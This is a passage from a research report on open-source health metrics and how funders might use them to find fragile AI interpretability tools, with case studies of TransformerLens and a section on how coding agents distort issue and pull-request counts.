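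Daily counts make ordinary working habits look unstable. A maintainer who makes two commits every weekday and rests at weekends has a daily variation of 0.63, which fails the 0.50 limit. Weekly totals remove this effect. They lowered the median variation across the sample from 1.18 to 0.62, but most projects still failed. The maintainer in this example would now pass, with a weekly variation of 0, but would still add nothing to the index because of the band.

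Lifetime totals make old projects look worse. The original formula divides the issues closed in the past five years by all the issues ever opened. If a project has received 10,000 issues and closed 4,000 of them in the past five years, its ratio is only 0.4, even if it closed nearly every issue opened in that time. Adejumo and Johnson instead divided by the issues opened during the five years, and did the same for pull requests.

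Means overstate typical delays here, as they do for response times. Half of the 90 projects took more than 128 days on average to resolve an issue, but 64 projects had a median of 14 days or less. Only 28 projects had a mean pull request review time within the five-day limit, while 90 had a median within it.

The formula's time factor explains more of the failures than the lifetime totals do. Even a project that closed every issue would need to resolve them in about 2.3 days on average to reach the required rate of 0.30. For pull requests, the limit is 1.5 days. These limits contradict the index's separate criteria, which allow means of 14 days for issues and 5 days for pull requests. A project that averaged 14 days could not score above 0.07 on issue resolution. The fastest project in the sample averaged 3.5 days, which limits its rate to 0.22, so changing the total alone would probably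 not have let any project pass.

A project could pass a criterion and still score zero, because the bands also have upper limits. Of the 22 projects that passed the revised issue criterion, 16 scored zero because they were at or above the upper limit. The same happened to 16 of the 34 that passed on pull requests and to 83 of the 86 that passed on engagement.

Adejumo and Johnson then fitted new bands to the projects that passed. For each component, they set the target at the median of those projects and the allowed deviation at about one and a half times the projects' typical distance from that median. The target rose from 0.40 to 0.62 for issues, from 0.50 to 0.56 for pull requests, and from an original guess of 0.35 to 3.71 for engagement. Many more projects then scored above zero, but this method ensures that at least half of the projects used for fitting will do so, whatever their condition.

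The sample contained only large, live projects, so the test can't show whether the index separates healthy projects from failing ones. Adejumo and Johnson also claim that engagement declines several months before developers leave. A funder could use such a warning, but their results include no analysis of departures.

The index also works poorly for small alignment tools, because they may have few issues and pull requests and hold some of their discussion on Slack. Its five-year window is longer than Neuronpedia's code has been public. The window also delays warnings, because if a project stopped all work six months ago, nine-tenths of the window still covers the active period.

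### CHAOSS's viability models

CHAOSS's viability models are for people deciding whether to use a project. *OSS Project Viability* divides the question into four categories: compliance and security, governance, community engagement, and strategy. Governance covers maintainers' work, and community engagement covers adoption and participation by developers and users.

Some of the measures are proxies. The compliance and security model includes licence information and the OpenSSF Best Practices badge, which projects earn by meeting a list of good practices. CHAOSS uses the badge to indicate whether a project responds to security incidents and has enough protections, so that a company doesn't have to run expensive scans on every candidate. A small research tool may lack the badge because nobody applied for one, so a missing badge is weak evidence of a security problem.

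CHAOSS treats viability as an aggregate but does not set one pass mark. It points out that a result unacceptable to a telecommunications company may suit a start-up, because the two can tolerate different amounts of risk. Missing data also limits any combined score. When CHAOSS compared its two main programs at the time, GrimoireLab and Augur, neither could calculate upstream code dependencies. Only one could report declared licences, and only the other could report how long defects took to resolve.

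A funder would also need to read the result differently from a company choosing software. If a project has too few maintainers, the company can choose another, but the funder may want to support it because it is weak and researchers have no substitute. The models can help both describe the weakness, but a low total should lead the funder to look more closely, not reject the tool.

### The OpenSSF Scorecard

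The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) launched Scorecard in November 2020 to reduce the manual work of judging a package's security. It runs 18 standard checks on a repository and scores each from 0 to 10. The overall score is an average of these, weighted by risk, with weights of 10 for critical checks, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. OpenSSF scans a million widely used projects every week and publishes the results, so a funder may be able to look up a project's score without running the tool.

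The Maintained check comes closest to measuring project health. Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, give its formula as

score = 10 × (commits + issue activity) / (90/7),

with a maximum of 10. Both counts cover the past 90 days, and issue activity means issues and comments from the project's owners, members and collaborators. About one commit a week therefore earns full marks, but so do 13 commits on a single afternoon. Archived projects and those less than 90 days old score zero, so a brand-new safety tool gets the same score as a dead one.

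The check reacts late when a busy project stops. Suppose a sole maintainer makes ten commits a week and then leaves, and nobody comments on issues. The score stays at 10 for about 80 days, because enough old commits remain within the 90-day window, then falls to 0 in little more than a week. Until then, the check gives a project with one maintainer the same score as a project with ten. OpenSSF also cautions in the check's documentation that low activity isn't always a problem, and gives the example of a small library that tests whether a number is even, which would rarely need work.

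OpenSSF Scorecard's total score drops only slightly when a project is abandoned. The Maintained check has a weight of 7.5 out of 105, so an archived project with perfect marks on every other check would score 9.3 out of 10. Another check tests whether contributors come from at least two organisations, which is roughly a test of whether the elephant factor could be above 1. It has the lowest weight, and the weekly scans omit it because running it on so many projects takes too many resources.

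Two Scorecard totals may not cover the same checks. When Scorecard can't find conclusive evidence for a practice, it records −1 and leaves that check out of the average, according to *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022).

Several studies have compared Scorecard results with security vulnerabilities, but not with abandonment. Albrecht and Reitmann cite research in which Scorecard identified vulnerable projects with 78 percent accuracy. They also report that in the 2022 study, each extra point on the total score was associated with a 0.5-unit increase in the vulnerability count. The study attributed this to projects with better practices, which tend to be more popular and so attract more scrutiny. The Maintained check was one of the key predictors of reported vulnerabilities, but a funder cannot use these results to estimate how likely maintenance is to stop.

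Tsakpinis and colleagues tested whether the Maintained score is predictable. They reconstructed three years of scores for 3,220 repositories linked to the most central 1 percent of packages on PyPI, leaving out those that scored 0 or 10 throughout. Their models used three to twelve months of history to forecast up to six months ahead. The models were over 95 percent accurate at predicting whether a project's score would be low, moderate or high, and over 79 percent accurate at predicting whether it would fall, hold steady or rise.

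Preparing a successor at TransformerLens took about six months, so a forecast that far ahead is closer to what a funder needs than the score alone. But in a one-month forecast, about two-thirds of the 90-day window has already passed. Projects' scores also tend to change little from month to month, so a model can be accurate overall and still miss many of the sharp drops that would matter most.

The sample is another limit, since specialist alignment tools are unlikely to be among the most central packages. An earlier study found that 75.9 percent of packages across PyPI scored 0 on Maintained, so the check can't rank most of them by how badly they need help.

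### One score or a small panel

Scores with similar purposes can disagree substantially. Albrecht and Reitmann built the Dependency Confidence Index (DCI) from nine factors, including security, project health and release cadence, and took the weights from a survey of ten developers. On 92 popular Python packages, the correlation between DCI and Scorecard was only 0.396, even though DCI uses some Scorecard data. Repeating the calculation gave identical results, which shows that the program is consistent but not that its scores are right.

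The ten developers ranked security, code quality and project health as the most important factors, but most of the packages already had high security scores. Development processes and dependency management therefore accounted for more of the differences between packages. Similarly, if nearly every tool depended on one person, contributor concentration would barely affect a funder's ranking, even with a large weight.

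Averaging can also hide the weakness a funder is looking for. Suppose two invented tools have scores from 0 to 1 on four equally weighted measures:

| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of replies | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Pull requests closed | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Regular releases | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Someone able to replace the lead maintainer | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Lowest score | 0.0 | 0.7 |

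The average ranks X as healthier, although X would stop if one person left. Using the lowest score instead would fit the definition of a fragile tool better, but a single measurement error could decide the result. Django's issue score, for example, was zero because a GitHub feature was disabled.

A single score applies the same rules to every tool, which makes it harder for a grant-maker to favour a familiar project and justify the choice afterwards. It is also useful for sorting thousands of projects. But a funder with a few dozen alignment tools has time to read four or five numbers for each. Separate numbers also show what kind of help a tool needs, such as money if its runway is short or recruitment if its maintainer has no successor.

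The panel still needs a clear purpose. TODO Group's *Using Metrics in your OSPO*, a guide for companies' open-source offices, recommends starting with a goal and choosing metrics to serve it, since an average issue age of 10.3 days is uninformative on its own. For a funder looking for fragile tools, the most relevant metrics are the shares of work done by the top two contributors, how steady commits are, how quickly maintainers respond, and the runway. Reporting them separately doesn't make any of them a better predictor, and someone still has to judge what they mean together.

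A total score is best used to decide which tools a funder should examine first. A funder that calculates one should publish its components, weights and date, because a change in the formula can look like a change in a project, as with the LFX Insights health score. OpenSSF warns that projects can reach the same Scorecard total in different ways. Since version 5, Scorecard has also reported individual findings, such as whether a repository is archived. A funder could record similar facts, such as whether a second person can publish a release.

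## What would the metrics have shown about TransformerLens and other alignment tools?

TransformerLens has changed its lead developer twice since 2022, so its history shows what a funder could have learned from public data before each handover. The metrics would have shown well in advance that the library depended heavily on one person, but not when that person would step back or run out of funding, or how far the library had fallen behind the models researchers wanted to study.

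### The handover of 2024

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, and Ecosyste.ms dates its repository to 26 August 2022. At the end of March 2024, Joseph Bloom, who had developed SAELens, asked Bryce Meyer to become primary maintainer. Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience but no research background, started part time in April. He recalls in *TransformerLens 2.0* that many pull requests had been waiting quite some time for a reply. In his first month, he and other contributors dealt with all of them, merging about 30 from around 20 people.

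Two of the starter metrics, time to first response and the change request closure ratio, should have looked poor by early 2024, when people were offering code and nobody was reviewing it. A funder who noticed could have paid for a maintainer. But the metrics would have detected the shortage of maintainers only after it began, and Meyer gives no dates that show how long it had lasted.

The closure ratio would also have overstated the recovery, since it jumps when maintainers clear a backlog. Meyer described the issue tracker as still full of unaddressed items. On 22 May 2024 Ecosyste.ms recorded 78 open issues, which probably include open pull requests because GitHub counts the two together.

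### Three absence factors for one project

Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats* counts 102 pull requests by 36 people. Meyer opened 43, and the next four people opened 5, 4, 4 and 4. The contributor absence factor is 3, because Meyer and the next person together opened 48, which is less than half of the total (51), and a third person brings the sum to 52. Meyer opened more than eight times as many pull requests as anyone else, so the project relied more on one person than a factor of 3 suggests.

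The page gives only the number of days since its last update, so readers could easily mistake the count for a current one. It almost certainly dates from about June 2024. The people the page lists as filing issues match those who filed them between April and June of that year, and its list of leading authors omits the second most active contributor of the following winter.

A funder can check the figure against Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*, which lists a hundred consecutive items at a time. Counting the authors by hand in two saved copies, one from 2024 and a later one, gives different results:

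| Approximate period | Pull requests | Opened by Meyer | Opened by the next person | Absence factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2024, including some from before Meyer started | 102 | 43 (42%) | 5 | 3 |
| April to June 2024 | 76 | 41 (54%) | 3 | 1 |
| October 2024 to early February 2025 | 77 | 33 (43%) | 23 | 2 |

The count of 102 appears to include all 76 from April to June. If so, only two of the other 26 are Meyer's, and most of the 26 probably date from the months before he took over. The factor of 3 therefore mixes a period with no active maintainer and one when a single maintainer did most of the work. The factor for April to June alone is the lowest possible, and it better reflects the project's dependence on Meyer.

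Pull requests also vary in size. In spring 2024, Meyer opened one to move a report on test coverage, another to undo the move and a third to put the report somewhere else. The following winter, an account called degenfabian opened nine separate pull requests that each removed the same kind of operation from a different function. If those nine counted as one, the total for the period would fall from 77 to 69, Meyer's share would rise from 43 to 48 percent, and the factor would barely stay at 2.

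The account probably belongs to Fabian, whom Meyer called his mentee in a later funding appeal. Fabian had opened 30 percent of the pull requests, compared with 5 percent for the next contributor, and the absence factor had risen from 1 to 2 largely because of him. These numbers made him look like the obvious successor, but when Meyer stepped back, the new primary maintainer was Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer in a previous job and does not appear in any of these counts. Bloom had found Meyer through personal contact too. The absence factor can show that a second person knows the code, but a funder would have to ask whether that person wants to run the project.

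Meyer opened all eight pull requests in the later copy that prepared a release, from version 2.8 to version 2.13. That doesn't prove that nobody else could publish a version, but it gives a funder a good reason to ask, which the overall factor of 2 would not have done.

Counting maintainers, the people with special rights, would have been even more reassuring. Ecosyste.ms listed three active maintainers in the mid-2024 data: Meyer with 48 issues and pull requests, Arthur Conmy with 5 and Nanda with 2. A funder who counted maintainers, as LFX Insights does, could have concluded that the library had three people to rely on. By July 2025, Nanda had not been involved for some time, by his own account.

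### The funding gap of 2025

When he took the job, Meyer hoped to work on TransformerLens full time for at least a year. The Long-Term Future Fund was a natural place to look for the money, since it had been paying Logan Smith, an independent researcher, $40,000 every six months and described one of his grants as support for building language-model tools for alignment research. The fund's reports cover grants from January 2022 to March 2024, just before Meyer started, so a funder would have to check the fund's database for any grant to him.

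The reports show how uncertain such support could be. Bergal and colleagues state that the fund had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July 2023, after spending about $1 million a month that spring. At that rate, the reserve would have lasted about a month. The fund put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40 percent of the grants that met its standard for funding. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that this standard peaked around September 2023, partly because the fund was short of cash, and fell once donations recovered.

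Zhang and colleagues also announced a stricter standard for grants in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which TransformerLens is built to support. The fund called the change mild to moderate and said it thought other funders and employers now supported the field better. A maintainer applying for renewal could therefore face a higher standard because of the fund's bank balance or its view of the field, even if the tool was doing well. A funder estimating a tool's runway should also ask how long its backers' money will last.

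In July 2025 Meyer asked on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for Fabian. If donors gave the full $30,000, he expected he could manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the first two months. He disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit from the work, though he would not gain financially.

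Meyer's share works out to $5,000 a month. Nanda's $13,000 therefore gave the project a runway of two months, far less than the half year it later took to prepare a successor. The remaining $17,000 of the target would have paid Meyer for another 3.4 months, until about the end of December. Until more money arrived, almost all of the known funding came from one donor, Nanda, though Austin Chen had added what he called a small donation.

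In other comments on the appeal, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, a supporter, wrote that over 500 public repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta's research division and from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which both study AI safety. Callum McDougall called it invaluable to the creation of ARENA, the training course. Both wanted donors to contribute, but a funder can check the number of dependents independently. With that many dependents and two months of funding, TransformerLens would have stood out on any list that included both figures.

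No repository metric would have shown the funding gap. Nanda knew about it because he knew the project and had often heard researchers complain about the problem Meyer wanted to solve. A funder without such contacts could have found the public appeal, but only because Meyer had written one. Tools whose developers know fewer potential donors would benefit most if someone routinely asked those developers about money.

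Meyer later reported, probably in late 2025, that a test version of TransformerLens 3.0 was out and that full-time development had funding through the end of the year. He did not say where the money came from. Larson took over in February 2026. If the funding ended in December, the handover came within about two months, but this may be a coincidence, since Larson writes only that Meyer needed to take a step back. Larson also does not say in his announcement who pays for his time, so a funder who wants to prevent a third sudden handover should start by asking him.

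### What a funder could have known before February 2026

| What a funder could have checked | When | Months before Larson took over | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pull requests by the top contributor | June 2024 | 20 | Meyer opened more than half |
| Who prepares releases | February 2025 | 12 | Meyer prepared all eight |
| Committed money | July 2025 | 7 | Two months of funding |
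| New regular contributors | Autumn 2025 | 3 to 5 | Larson had started to contribute |

The contributor data would have shown that losing one person would matter, but not when it could happen. That warning would have left plenty of time to prepare a successor. The runway would have supplied a date, but only seven months ahead, which was just enough time to prepare a successor if a funder acted at once. Checking both would have given the best warning.

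The other starter metrics looked healthy in the winter of 2024–2025. Eight releases in about four months is a fast pace for any research library. Of the 77 pull requests opened in that period, 64 (83 percent) had closed when Ecosyste.ms stored the list. Meyer's requests raised the figure, since 31 of his 33 had closed. Of the 21 from people other than Meyer and Fabian, 14 (two-thirds) had closed, and some of the rest were only days or weeks old. A funder who wants to know how well outsiders fare should exclude the maintainer's pull requests.

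The record on issues was less encouraging, and an analyst who looked only at pull requests would have missed it. Twelve of the 23 issues filed that winter were still open. So were 12 of the 24 filed between April and June 2024, even though the stored list dates from at least four months after the last of them was filed.

TransformerLens survived both handovers, so a study that followed it until 2026 would count it as active, and its earlier absence factor of 1 would look like a false alarm. But its survival depended on Meyer knowing an interested, experienced engineer and staying available to help. Development of another tool with the same metrics could have stopped if its maintainer had fewer contacts.

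### Falling behind new models

In the spring of 2024, almost two years before version 3.0, Meyer predicted that the library's lag behind new models would grow "exponentially" as more of them appeared. Users had told him that missing models were one of their most common problems. His three possible remedies were plug-ins that outside developers could publish themselves, a more flexible way to configure models within the library, and a general wrapper around models from Hugging Face. The wrapper is close to the design that Larson released on 17 April 2026.

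Meyer's announcement was a clearer warning than the issue data. Ten of the 24 issues from April to June 2024 name a model in their titles, as do 12 of the 23 from the following winter. That suggests a persistent burden, but most of these issues report faults in models the library already supported. Only one of the 24 is an explicit request for a new model family, Baichuan, and it was still open at least four months later.

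Four issues in the winter list were requests for new models, and three had closed. Contributors had quickly added support for Qwen 2.5 and QwQ, while the request for OLMo remained open with an unfinished pull request. A high closure rate would not have shown how much work the requests took, because every new model required more manual work. These lists contain only the newest items at two dates, so they could have missed the growing number of older requests that Larson described. They also can't include researchers who found their model unsupported and chose another library without filing an issue.

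Counting labels would also have been misleading. Three of the four winter requests carry the label "model-request", but the Baichuan request does not. Meyer had introduced a standard form for reporting model compatibility in the autumn of 2024. A funder who tracked the label could therefore have mistaken better record-keeping for rising demand.

The old design would even have scored better on activity metrics. Supporting Microsoft's Phi-4 took one pull request for the model and two for its documentation, and all three count as healthy activity. In version 3.0, one adapter serves every model with the same architecture, so many new models should need no new code. If pull requests fall after the change, the library may simply need less work.

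The list of supported models is a better measure of lag. Meyer gave a total of about 200 models for version 2 and almost 5,000 for the test release of version 3, though he described the latter as hypothetical. Larson gave 9,000 at the launch. These totals come from the maintainers and are little help in judging whether the library supports the models researchers are studying this month. Checking the list against the models named in twenty recent interpretability papers would be a fairer test.

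The issues also contain evidence of wrong results. The longest discussion in either list, with 42 comments, began with a report that the Mixtral model was generating nonsense. Another user reported that the library's output for Llama 3 did not match the Hugging Face version, and that issue was still open months later. By the winter, the maintainers had labeled two such reports, one about Gemma 2 and one about Llama 3.3, "implementation-inaccuracy". For a research library, the number and age of open issues with this label may be more useful than the average response time, though they depend on the maintainers applying the label.

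### TransformerLens since version 3.0

The project's introductory page now lists more than 50 architecture families, up from 48 at launch, and Larson is building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude model to draft new adapters. Some gaps remain. At launch, the new loader lacked the old one's options for splitting a model across several devices, which researchers may need for models too large for one graphics processor. Larson planned to work on this within three months, depending on users' priorities.

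The older loading method, HookedTransformer, is now a more immediate concern. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says the next major version will remove it. Existing code will work until then. TransformerLens' *Contributing* says the maintainers have suspended HookedTransformer's acceptance tests, which check that its main functions still work, because the tests interfered with each other. It says changes to HookedTransformer's internals arrive "essentially untested at the acceptance level".

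This matters to researchers who want to rerun older experiments, since an error introduced now might go unnoticed. They can reduce the risk by keeping the version they originally used. All four starter metrics could look excellent while the tests were suspended. The maintainers deserve credit for documenting the problem. A funder who read the contributing guide could offer specific help, such as paying an engineer to repair the tests.

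### tuned-lens and Transformer Debugger

Two other interpretability tools have had long periods with almost no development. tuned-lens, from the non-profit FAR AI, helps researchers see how a model builds up its prediction layer by layer. Transformer Debugger, from OpenAI's Superalignment team, lets them explore the behaviour of small language models before writing any code. The figures below come from Ecosyste.ms' stored records for both tools and TransformerLens on the dates shown. A push is an upload of code to the repository.

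| | TransformerLens, 22 May 2024 | tuned-lens, 29 October 2024 | tuned-lens, 7 August 2025 | Transformer Debugger, 10 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 954 | 422 | 512 | 4,075 |
| Open issues | 78 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Last push | 21 May 2024 | 2 June 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 4 June 2024 |
| Days since last push | 1 | 149 | 0 | 310 |
| Latest tagged release | Several that spring | July 2023 | July 2023 | None |

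Stars are a poor guide to whether a tool is being maintained. Transformer Debugger had by far the most stars but had gone the longest without new code, and tuned-lens gained 90 stars in a period with almost no development. Open issue counts are no better, since the busiest project had the most open issues.

Both tuned-lens columns come from one record that Ecosyste.ms updated on 4 September 2025. The main entry had recent data, but the entry for the installable package still contained old data. A program that read the package entry would have reported 15 months without new code, instead of the four weeks shown by the main entry.

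Neither figure describes the project well. A 180-day rule would have counted tuned-lens as abandoned from the end of November 2024 and as active again after the push in August 2025. Ecosyste.ms recorded only that one push in the preceding year, and it barely changed the repository's size, so it is closer to the token revivals in *Beyond the Grave* than to a recovery.

Low activity can mean that a tool is finished or that its developers are neglecting it, and the best way to tell is to see what happens when someone asks for help. In the year to August 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded three new issues for tuned-lens, none of which was closed or received a comment, and one pull request, which was closed without being merged. The record also lists eight comments from that year elsewhere, so some replies may be missing from the issue data. On balance, tuned-lens looks more neglected than finished, because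 people are still reporting problems and seem to get few answers.

The harm from this is probably small. The package had 368 downloads in a month, and Ecosyste.ms listed one repository that depended on it, compared with more than 500 for TransformerLens. One person publishes it on PyPI and opened five of the eight pull requests with a recorded author. Those pull requests give it an absence factor of 1, the same as TransformerLens had in the spring of 2024. A funder who ranked the two by absence factor alone would have treated them as equally urgent.

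Transformer Debugger looks more like a finished research release. Its developers built it for GPT-2 models, which are old and no longer change, and never published a numbered version. Work stopped less than three months after the repository appeared in March 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/transformer-debugger issues and pull requests* lists two closed questions from one user, both from around the time of the last push and each with one comment. An error reported about two months later had no comments after four months. Replies and commits therefore stopped at about the same time, so time to first response would have given no earlier warning than the commits did.

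A finished tool can still cost money to run. Transformer Debugger's server reads its data from public storage on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so parts of the tool will stop working if OpenAI closes that storage, even if the code is sound. OpenAI had not archived the repository by April 2025, and FAR AI had not archived tuned-lens by August. Users would learn more from a sentence on each project's front page stating whether anyone still maintains it than they can from the metrics.

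These few chosen cases can't show how often the metrics would be right. TransformerLens is unusually easy to study because Meyer and Larson wrote long public accounts of their plans and difficulties. It is also still active, and a funder would want to compare it with libraries that lost their maintainer and never found another.

### SAELens, nnsight and Inspect

A funder would have to calculate the same figures for SAELens, nnsight and Inspect from their own repositories, using the same dates. The funder would also have to interpret the figures differently for each tool, because the tools depend on different things.

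SAELens is linked to TransformerLens. In 2024 Meyer removed a new feature for sparse autoencoders from TransformerLens and directed its users to SAELens. Later that year, TransformerLens 2.9.0 was released without declaring a package it needed, so some users could not load the library. The account that reported the fault, chanind, appears to belong to David Chanin, who helps maintain SAELens. The next two items in the list are Meyer's fix and the release of version 2.9.1. The response was excellent, but it depended on Meyer being available. SAELens could have a contributor absence factor of 3 and still have trouble if the one active maintainer of TransformerLens were away.

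The most relevant metric for nnsight and Inspect is the elephant factor. A university-based team built nnsight and a government institute built Inspect, so a single employer probably accounts for more than half of the work on each. A factor of 1 would show that dependence but not when the employer might change its priorities. The US National Science Foundation publishes an estimated end date for each of its awards, which gives a funder of nnsight at least one date to plan around. Inspect depends instead on the UK AI Security Institute's budget, so a funder would have to ask the institute how many engineers it intends to keep on the project.

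## What can mislead the metrics now that software agents open issues and write code?

The pull request counts that showed TransformerLens's dependence on Meyer were informative because a person had to write each request. Coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and submit code with little supervision, have made such counts less informative. An agent can open an issue, propose a fix and answer a comment within minutes, and GitHub often records these events the same way it records a person's work.

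In May 2026, Nesbitt reviewed the released CHAOSS metrics in *CHAOSS metrics in 2026*. Most of them count events in a repository. He argues that these counts were useful because each event used to take somebody effort, such as ten minutes to write an issue or an afternoon to prepare a pull request. Agents have removed most of that effort for contributors but not for the maintainers who judge the contributions. A rising count may now mean only that more people are pointing agents at a project.

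Agents are common enough for their effect on the metrics to matter. *Agentic Much* (2026) used the traces that agents leave, such as co-author lines on commits, to estimate that 16 to 23 percent of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted agents. A later version put the share at 22 to 29 percent in February 2026. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests written by agents.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted most of the pull requests written with Claude Code, usually with little human modification. But a maintainer who runs an agent on their own project has reason to accept what it produces, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show how often projects accept generated pull requests from strangers. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey in which respondents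 estimated that 25 percent of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI submissions, often called slop. The estimate was 31 percent for projects with more than 50 contributors. These are the impressions of 234 people, but they suggest that a small alignment tool gets less slop than a famous project.

### What generated reports did to curl

Nesbitt's main example is curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of how AI changed his work. These accounts support only part of Nesbitt's argument.

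In 2025 and early 2026, people sent curl many worthless vulnerability reports. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that this changed in March 2026. Almost every report now involves AI, and the volume is higher than ever, but 15 to 16 percent identify a real vulnerability, at least matching the share in 2024. Nesbitt's claim that the proportion of useful items was falling was already out of date for curl.

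Stenberg's point about effort still holds. By late May, the reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to his *The pressure* (2026). If the share of real vulnerabilities is about the same as it was then, the number the team has to fix has also risen about four to five times. For each report, Stenberg has to check the claim, write a fix, work out when the fault first appeared and draft a public warning, and a count of reports doesn't measure that work.

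GitHub data would show only the side effects of the reports, because curl receives the reports themselves on a separate site, HackerOne. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, apologised for not merging more of the waiting pull requests, because security reports had taken up his time. The team then refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. According to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), issues and pull requests piled up on GitHub during the break, and their numbers returned to normal soon afterwards.

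The closure ratio would probably have looked poor in June because the maintainers were overworked, and in July because they were recovering. Stenberg considered the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but someone who had only the ratio could have mistaken it for the start of a decline.

### Response times and closure ratios

Nesbitt gives the example of a project that used to receive twenty issues a month and now receives two hundred. Its response times can worsen even if the maintainers do as much work as before. How much they worsen depends on how the maintainers handle the extra issues and how the analyst summarises the data.

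Suppose a project receives 200 issues in a month, many of them generated by software agents, and its sole maintainer can answer 20 a month. If the maintainer answers them in order of arrival, 180 are still waiting at the end of the month, which is nine months' work. If the maintainer instead answers only the 20 that matter, the median wait among answered issues may not change. The median can't be calculated if unanswered issues are included, because nine-tenths of the issues have had no reply. Leaving generated issues open is a sensible way to save time, but it raises the average age of open issues, which looks like neglect.

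A triage program, which sorts new issues and posts a first comment, has the opposite effect unless the analyst can recognise its replies and leave them out. Those replies are hard to recognise when a language model writes them. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four maintainers said they used AI tools to help vet contributions, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). Some of them will read a summary and write the reply themselves, which for a contributor's purposes is a human response.

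The closure ratio can improve under a flood of slop. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers rarely merged the requests they had flagged as slop and typically closed them within three days. A project that receives 20 serious pull requests in a quarter and 60 generated ones might look like this:

| | Serious requests only | With 60 generated requests |
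|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20 | 80 |
| Closed | 10 | 70 |
| Merged | 10 | 10 |
| Closed as a share of opened | 50% | 88% |
| Merged as a share of opened | 50% | 13% |

The maintainers have handled the serious requests no better or worse than before, but the closure ratio now makes them look as if they are nearly keeping up. The merged share makes them look as if they have become unwelcoming, which is how people traditionally read a falling acceptance rate. Nesbitt points out that a high acceptance rate may now be the worse sign, because it could mean that the maintainers have stopped reviewing.

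Some maintainers have reacted by restricting outside contributions. GitHub now lets them limit who may open issues and pull requests (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era*). *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that several AI-related projects, including the drawing tool tldraw, refuse outside pull requests and use their own agents instead. When a project does this, its number of new contributors falls immediately and its closure ratio may rise, even if nothing else about the project has changed. An analyst who finds a sudden break in a trend should check the repository's settings first.

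### Contributors, commits and releases

CHAOSS's metric for new contributors counts each new account as a new person, so one person running several agents with separate accounts can look like several new contributors. Nesbitt warns that the number of new contributors could peak in the month when the only real maintainer stops reading messages. The rate at which first-time contributors return, which CHAOSS uses to judge how well a project welcomes people, has the same problem.

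Large numbers of newcomers can be genuine. Version 8.22.0 of curl had 43 authors, 29 of them new. Finding out how many might become maintainers would require looking at what they wrote and whether they answered questions about it.

The most serious problem for a funder is a maintainer who has left but still appears active. A maintainer might set up a repository to merge any pull request that passes its tests, then lose interest. Dependabot, GitHub's program for updating dependencies, would keep proposing changes, and GitHub would keep merging them under the maintainer's name. CHAOSS's count of inactive contributors would not include the maintainer, and the contributor absence factor would stay at 1.

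A project with a very engaged lead developer can also have an absence factor of 1. In January 2026, Stenberg recorded his 20,000th commit to curl (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026). That was 53 percent of the project's 37,604 commits, so its absence factor over its whole life is 1. A reader who saw only that number could not tell whether he was still active or had left.

Automated commits also undermine the best-supported warning sign, the steadiness of commits. Xiao and colleagues trained their model on projects that began between 2012 and early 2019, when a project with commits on many different days usually had a person who kept coming back. A scheduled agent can now produce the same pattern, and their data can't show whether the pattern predicts survival in that case.

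Agents may also inflate commit counts by writing code that soon needs replacing. Vaughan (2026), in *What 33,000 Agentic Pull Requests Reveal*, cites a study in which named parts of agents' code survived for 3 days, compared with 34 for people's code. These exact figures are second-hand and need checking. But if agents rewrite code that often, each replacement adds commits without necessarily improving the software.

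Release frequency has also become less informative. Some projects publish a small release whenever they merge a dependency update, so the rate can rise without human work. Others have slowed down to guard against hostile updates. According to Stenberg, curl's maintainers moved version 8.23.0 up by a few weeks, to 14 October 2026, because of one serious vulnerability. The shorter gap between releases showed that they could respond to an emergency, but it didn't mean that they had more time for the project.

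### Telling agents from people

CHAOSS has a metric called Bot Activity that is meant to help remove agents from the data. Nesbitt says it covers accounts that are labelled as bots or that post on a bot-like schedule. That includes Dependabot, but not an agent that posts at hours when a person might, through a personal access token, a credential that lets a program act as its owner.

Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* shows what a filter of this kind can leave out. It counted 88,943 pull requests in 30 days from the account of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. The true total is higher, because the report covers only bot accounts and misses work that an agent wrote but a developer submitted.

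Asking people to disclose AI use helps only a little. Vanderose found that contributors disclosed it in 14 percent of the pull requests that maintainers had identified as slop. That figure doesn't describe AI use in general because it leaves out good contributions that nobody flagged. In the Linux Foundation survey, only about one in five contributors said they never mentioned AI, though people who hide it may also be less willing to say so in a survey. Curl required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning those reporters failed because they could open a new account the next day.

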